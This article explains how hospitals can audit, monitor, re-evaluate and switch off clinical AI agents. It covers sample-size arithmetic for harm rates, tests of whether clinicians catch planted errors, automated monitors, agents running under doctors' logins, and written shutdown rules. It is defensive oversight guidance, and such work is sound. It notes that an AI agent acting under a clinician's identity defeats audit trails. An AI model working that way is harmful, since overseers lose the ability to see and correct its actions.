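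If the true rate of harmful output is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases contain none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 99 cases, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is 3%, so the audit's upper 95% limit for *p* is about 3%. By that summer, clinicians were using the tool about 400 times a day, and a rate near that limit would have meant about 12 harmful answers a day.

The later physician review by Agweyu and colleagues found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of 1,469 encounters, well above the limit. Chance is very unlikely to explain why the audit found none in 99 outputs. If 7.8% of outputs had been harmful by the audit's standard, the probability of that result would have been about one in 3,000.

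Different definitions probably explain more of the gap. Penda's team gave each output one overall score, so a mostly excellent answer with one bad recommendation could have earned a 3 or 4. The later reviewers judged separately whether the response contained anything harmful, so one bad recommendation was enough to count the response as harmful.

The threshold for harm matters too. The later reviewers considered 37 of the 115 harmful responses a major concern, which is 2.5% of encounters. If Penda's team would have given a score of 1 only for problems that serious, it had about an 8% chance of finding none, so that result would be a little lucky but plausible.

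The raters also differed. Penda's own quality team did the audit, and a panel of trained physicians did the later review. People who have worked on a tool may unintentionally rate its output more generously, but they may also know better which advice is practical in their clinics. The tool may have changed too. Penda launched it in February 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model used in the later review. The later review also covered only the longest type of feedback, several paragraphs per case, which leaves more room for harmful statements.

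A hospital can avoid most of this confusion by writing down its definition of harm before the audit, having outside clinicians rate at least some of the cases, and recording the software version. Two raters should independently judge some of the same cases. If they disagree about which answers are harmful, adding more cases won't fix the problem.

### How many cases to review

The right sample size depends on the question. The figures below assume a harm rate of about 1% and five minutes of a reviewer's time per case:

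| Question | Cases needed | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rate below 1%? | 300, with no harmful output among them | 25 hours |
| Roughly what is the rate? | 1,000, which should contain about ten harmful outputs | 83 hours |
| Has the rate doubled since last year? | 2,300 from each year, for an 80% chance of detecting it | 383 hours |

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give 1,000 cases as a minimum for detecting serious harm that occurs in about 1% of cases. Even a sample of that size gives only a rough estimate of the harm rate, since ten harmful outputs in 1,000 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

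Reviewing every message isn't a good alternative. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between patients and an AI coach, warns that clinicians who have to do this will tire and make errors, and that ad hoc review is likely to miss important failures.

Hospitals can find more harmful answers in the same reviewing hours by checking a larger share of the risky ones. Suppose an agent gives 10,000 answers a month, 1,000 of which include a dose. Reviewers check 200 of the dose answers and find six harmful (3%), then check 100 of the others and find one (1%). The overall rate is about 1.2%, because dose answers are only a tenth of the total. Dividing seven by 300 would give 2.3%, nearly twice the right figure. Hospitals still need to review a random sample of ordinary answers, even a small one, because it is the only way to discover a danger nobody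 thought to look for.

### Testing the reviewers

An audit of the agent's answers doesn't show whether clinicians would catch the bad ones. The audit that Amoei and colleagues propose is a useful start, because it records who got each case wrong. Clinicians first write down a diagnosis and plan without help. The agent then gets the same information, and evaluators score both against a standard fixed in advance. The paper gives an invented example of 1,000 cases:

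| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

If the two made errors independently, both would be wrong in about seven cases, so 15 is roughly twice the number expected by chance. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could refuse an agent when the ratio of observed to expected shared errors exceeds 1.2.

That threshold seems too strict. The agent in the example is right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong, which would make it a very good second opinion. Few hospitals could apply the rule anyway. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and an agent with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

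The 60 cases in which only the agent was wrong are more valuable because they are well suited to testing reviewers. Each contains a real mistake by the agent on a problem that a clinician working alone got right. A hospital can show these cases to other clinicians with the agent's answer attached and count how many get them wrong. Amoei and colleagues likewise want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the agent.

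This test is safest in a copy of the EHR that can't send orders to a pharmacy or laboratory. Each clinician might review 40 answers about past cases, ten of which contain a known error. The errors would include omissions and out-of-date values as well as false statements. The 30 sound answers show whether clinicians also reject good advice.

Ten errors are too few to grade a clinician. One who catches seven could have a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. If 30 clinicians each review ten errors and together catch 210 of the 300, the hospital can estimate its overall rate at about 70%, give or take five points or somewhat more. It can also see which kinds of error get through. Managers should therefore use the results to guide training and design, not to discipline individuals.

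Clinicians will probably do better in this test than at work, because knowing that they are being tested and seeing a wrong answer one time in four gives them reason to stay alert. A more realistic test would slip rare errors into ordinary work. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener straight afterwards that the image was a test.

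Hospitals shouldn't plant errors in the care of real patients. A passenger loses a minute to such a test, but a patient could get the wrong dose. Even if the software blocks the order, the doctor may already have told the patient to take the drug or phoned the pharmacy. The patient hasn't agreed to that risk and gets nothing in return. Clinicians might also reject good advice because they know the hospital sometimes plants bad advice.

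Fictitious patients are a reasonable compromise for some tasks. About once a month, a hospital could put an invented patient's message in a doctor's inbox with a flawed draft reply. It should tell staff beforehand that such messages exist, make sure no order for the invented patient can leave the system, and reveal the error as soon as the doctor approves or corrects the draft. Each message takes a few minutes away from real patients, which is a good reason to keep them rare. The method works poorly for face-to-face visits, which need a patient in the room.

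The hospital can also learn about doctors' reviews from the errors the agent makes in normal use, though only from those that someone eventually catches. When a pharmacist catches a wrong dose that a doctor approved, for example, the hospital learns something about the doctor's review without having exposed anyone to extra risk.

### Who is watching after launch

Few published reports of deployments describe monitoring after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

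Yesil's title goes further than this finding. Hospitals may have arrangements that nobody wrote up, and *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a separate review, found that studies report staff involvement inconsistently and often selectively. Twelve studies are also a small sample, and counterexamples include Penda's tracking of red alerts and Duke's repairs to Scout.

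Still, the gap is probably real, because it also appears in published guidance. Evans (2026) reviewed frameworks for building and evaluating decision-support software and found none that suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after launch. The problem also extends beyond language models. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) states that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust performance monitoring.

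Many hospitals rely on users to report problems, and this works best when the tool is new. Griot and colleagues found that feedback fell when the university hospital in Brussels opened its assistant to all staff after the pilot. They suggest that people report less once a tool becomes routine. Pilot users also know that someone wants their comments. A drop in reports therefore doesn't show that the tool is working well, and it leaves the hospital with less information about any problems.

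The mix of comments can also mislead. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, analysed 107 comments on Hyperscribe, an agent that turns recorded visits into chart entries. Between September and December, error reports fell from 79% of comments to 30%, and positive remarks rose from 14% to 45%. Meanwhile, the team, several of whom work for the company that makes Hyperscribe, had fixed specific faults, such as the agent recording a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own.

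Those repairs probably explain part of the change. But the same shift would appear if frustrated users stopped complaining, and 107 comments can't show how many notes contained an error.

Griot and colleagues recommend adding automated monitoring, which can cover every answer. Ordinary software can log failed searches and answers that cite a patient's old weight. Another language model can look for unsupported claims, although most of the claims flagged this way at Duke turned out to be fine. Someone therefore has to check samples of both what the automated monitor flags and what it passes.

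### When to evaluate again

An evaluation applies to a particular version of the agent, doing a particular task for particular patients. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that changes to the software, its inputs, the patients or the workflow should trigger a reassessment in proportion to the change. For a clinical AI agent, that might mean:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
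|---|---|---|
| New model version | Old errors disappear and unfamiliar ones replace them | All the test cases, and the test of reviewers |
| New prompt | A rule that fixes one problem causes another | The test cases, especially those near the changed rule |
| New patient group | Adult doses or normal ranges appear in answers about children | A local audit of that group, before launch |
| New task | Clinicians use a search tool to choose treatments | A fresh decision about approval, then a full evaluation |

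Hyperscribe's developers tested seven versions on the same 823 cases before releasing changes. Three rounds of work on its prompts and data structure left the median score at 83 to 84%. Updating the underlying models then raised the median to about 95%, and raised the score that three-quarters of notes exceeded from 58% to 81%. A model update can therefore change an agent's performance substantially even when its instructions stay the same.

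Building those tests took 20 clinicians 919 hours, including training. Running a new version through them cost about $3,600 in computing. A small hospital couldn't easily spare that many clinician hours, but several hospitals with the same agent could share the work and add cases of their own.

An update can lower the agent's overall error rate and still make its answers worse for some patients. Suppose the old version fails on 100 test cases and the new one on 60, including 25 that the old version got right. The update is still worth having, but clinicians have learned to look for the old mistakes and have never seen the 25 new ones. The hospital should compare the versions case by case and show clinicians examples of the new errors before the switch.

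*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that an AI system's behaviour can change even when the model stays the same, because patients, clinical practice and incoming data change. For instance, a laboratory might start reporting creatinine in different units without announcing it. If the hospital tested the agent every night on the same 50 questions with known answers, it would find many such faults by morning. It would have to replace some of the questions regularly, or developers may end up tuning the agent to them.

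### Agents that nobody approved

A hospital can't monitor an agent it doesn't know about. Handler notes that doctors often bypass their hospitals' IT departments to use AI in patient care. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a survey in which 72% of 250 leaders at American healthcare organisations said that staff at least occasionally deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. The survey came from Imprivata, which sells access-control software, and the published methods don't give the response rate.

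In September 2024, an AI note-taker joined an online meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital, though nobody there had invited it. It got in through the calendar of a doctor who had left the hospital fifteen months earlier but was still on the invitation list. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there.

An agent that can act inside the EHR could do more damage, particularly if it uses a doctor's login. In the Imprivata survey, 35% of organisations ran agents only under clinicians' identities, and another 46% did so for some agents. Sharing a login undermines almost every measure of oversight. If the log records that Dr Patel opened a result and renewed a prescription, nobody can tell whether she reviewed the agent's work or the agent did both. Her edit rate and review time become meaningless, and the hospital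 can't shut the agent out without locking her out too.

Each agent should have its own login, linked to the clinician it is working for. Its permissions should cover one task and expire when that task ends. The hospital also needs a register of its AI tools. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* recommends listing each tool's version, deployment date, responsible parties, authorised users and last review.

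A ban alone probably won't stop unapproved use, because doctors turn to these tools when they find them helpful. An approved agent that does the same job gives them less reason to use unapproved tools in secret. A period in which staff can declare, without punishment, which tools they use would also help the hospital find the riskiest ones.

### When to switch the agent off

The conditions for stopping an agent should be in writing before launch, because a hospital that has paid for one and come to depend on it can explain away almost any single bad case. Researchers haven't settled what the conditions should be. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists which measurements should trigger action among the open questions, along with how to measure over-reliance and alert fatigue. A hospital might begin with rules like these:

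1. The software stops the agent immediately if record search or logging fails, or if an answer contains another patient's data.
2. The person on duty pauses a task after one confirmed case of severe harm, or a near miss, from a fault that could recur.
3. The hospital pauses a task if a monthly sample of 200 answers contains six or more harmful ones.
4. The hospital narrows a task if clinicians catch too few errors in the latest test, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.
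5. The agent stops if nobody has completed an audit for two months.

The third rule shows why such thresholds need some arithmetic. If the true harm rate is an acceptable 1%, a sample of 200 will reach the threshold of six by chance in fewer than 2% of months, or about once in five years of monthly audits. If the rate triples to 3%, the rule has just over a 50% chance of catching the rise in the first month and about an 80% chance within two. A threshold of four would catch it sooner but would also cause a false alarm about one month in seven. The extra false alarms might be acceptable for an agent that suggests chemotherapy doses.

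Amoei and colleagues want named people to have the power to pause the tool. At least one of them should be reachable at night and able to act without calling a committee.

Shutting the agent down completely can also harm patients, because it may have been preventing errors, and clinicians may have stopped doing the checks it took over. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends being able to roll back to an earlier version as well as suspend the system. If only the dosing answers are faulty, the hospital can block those and leave record search running. Staff should practise working without the agent in case it has to be suspended.

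The hospital then has to find the patients the fault affected. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the software version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation whenever an answer materially affects care. With those records, a pharmacist could list every patient whose dose came from the faulty version and start calling them the same day.
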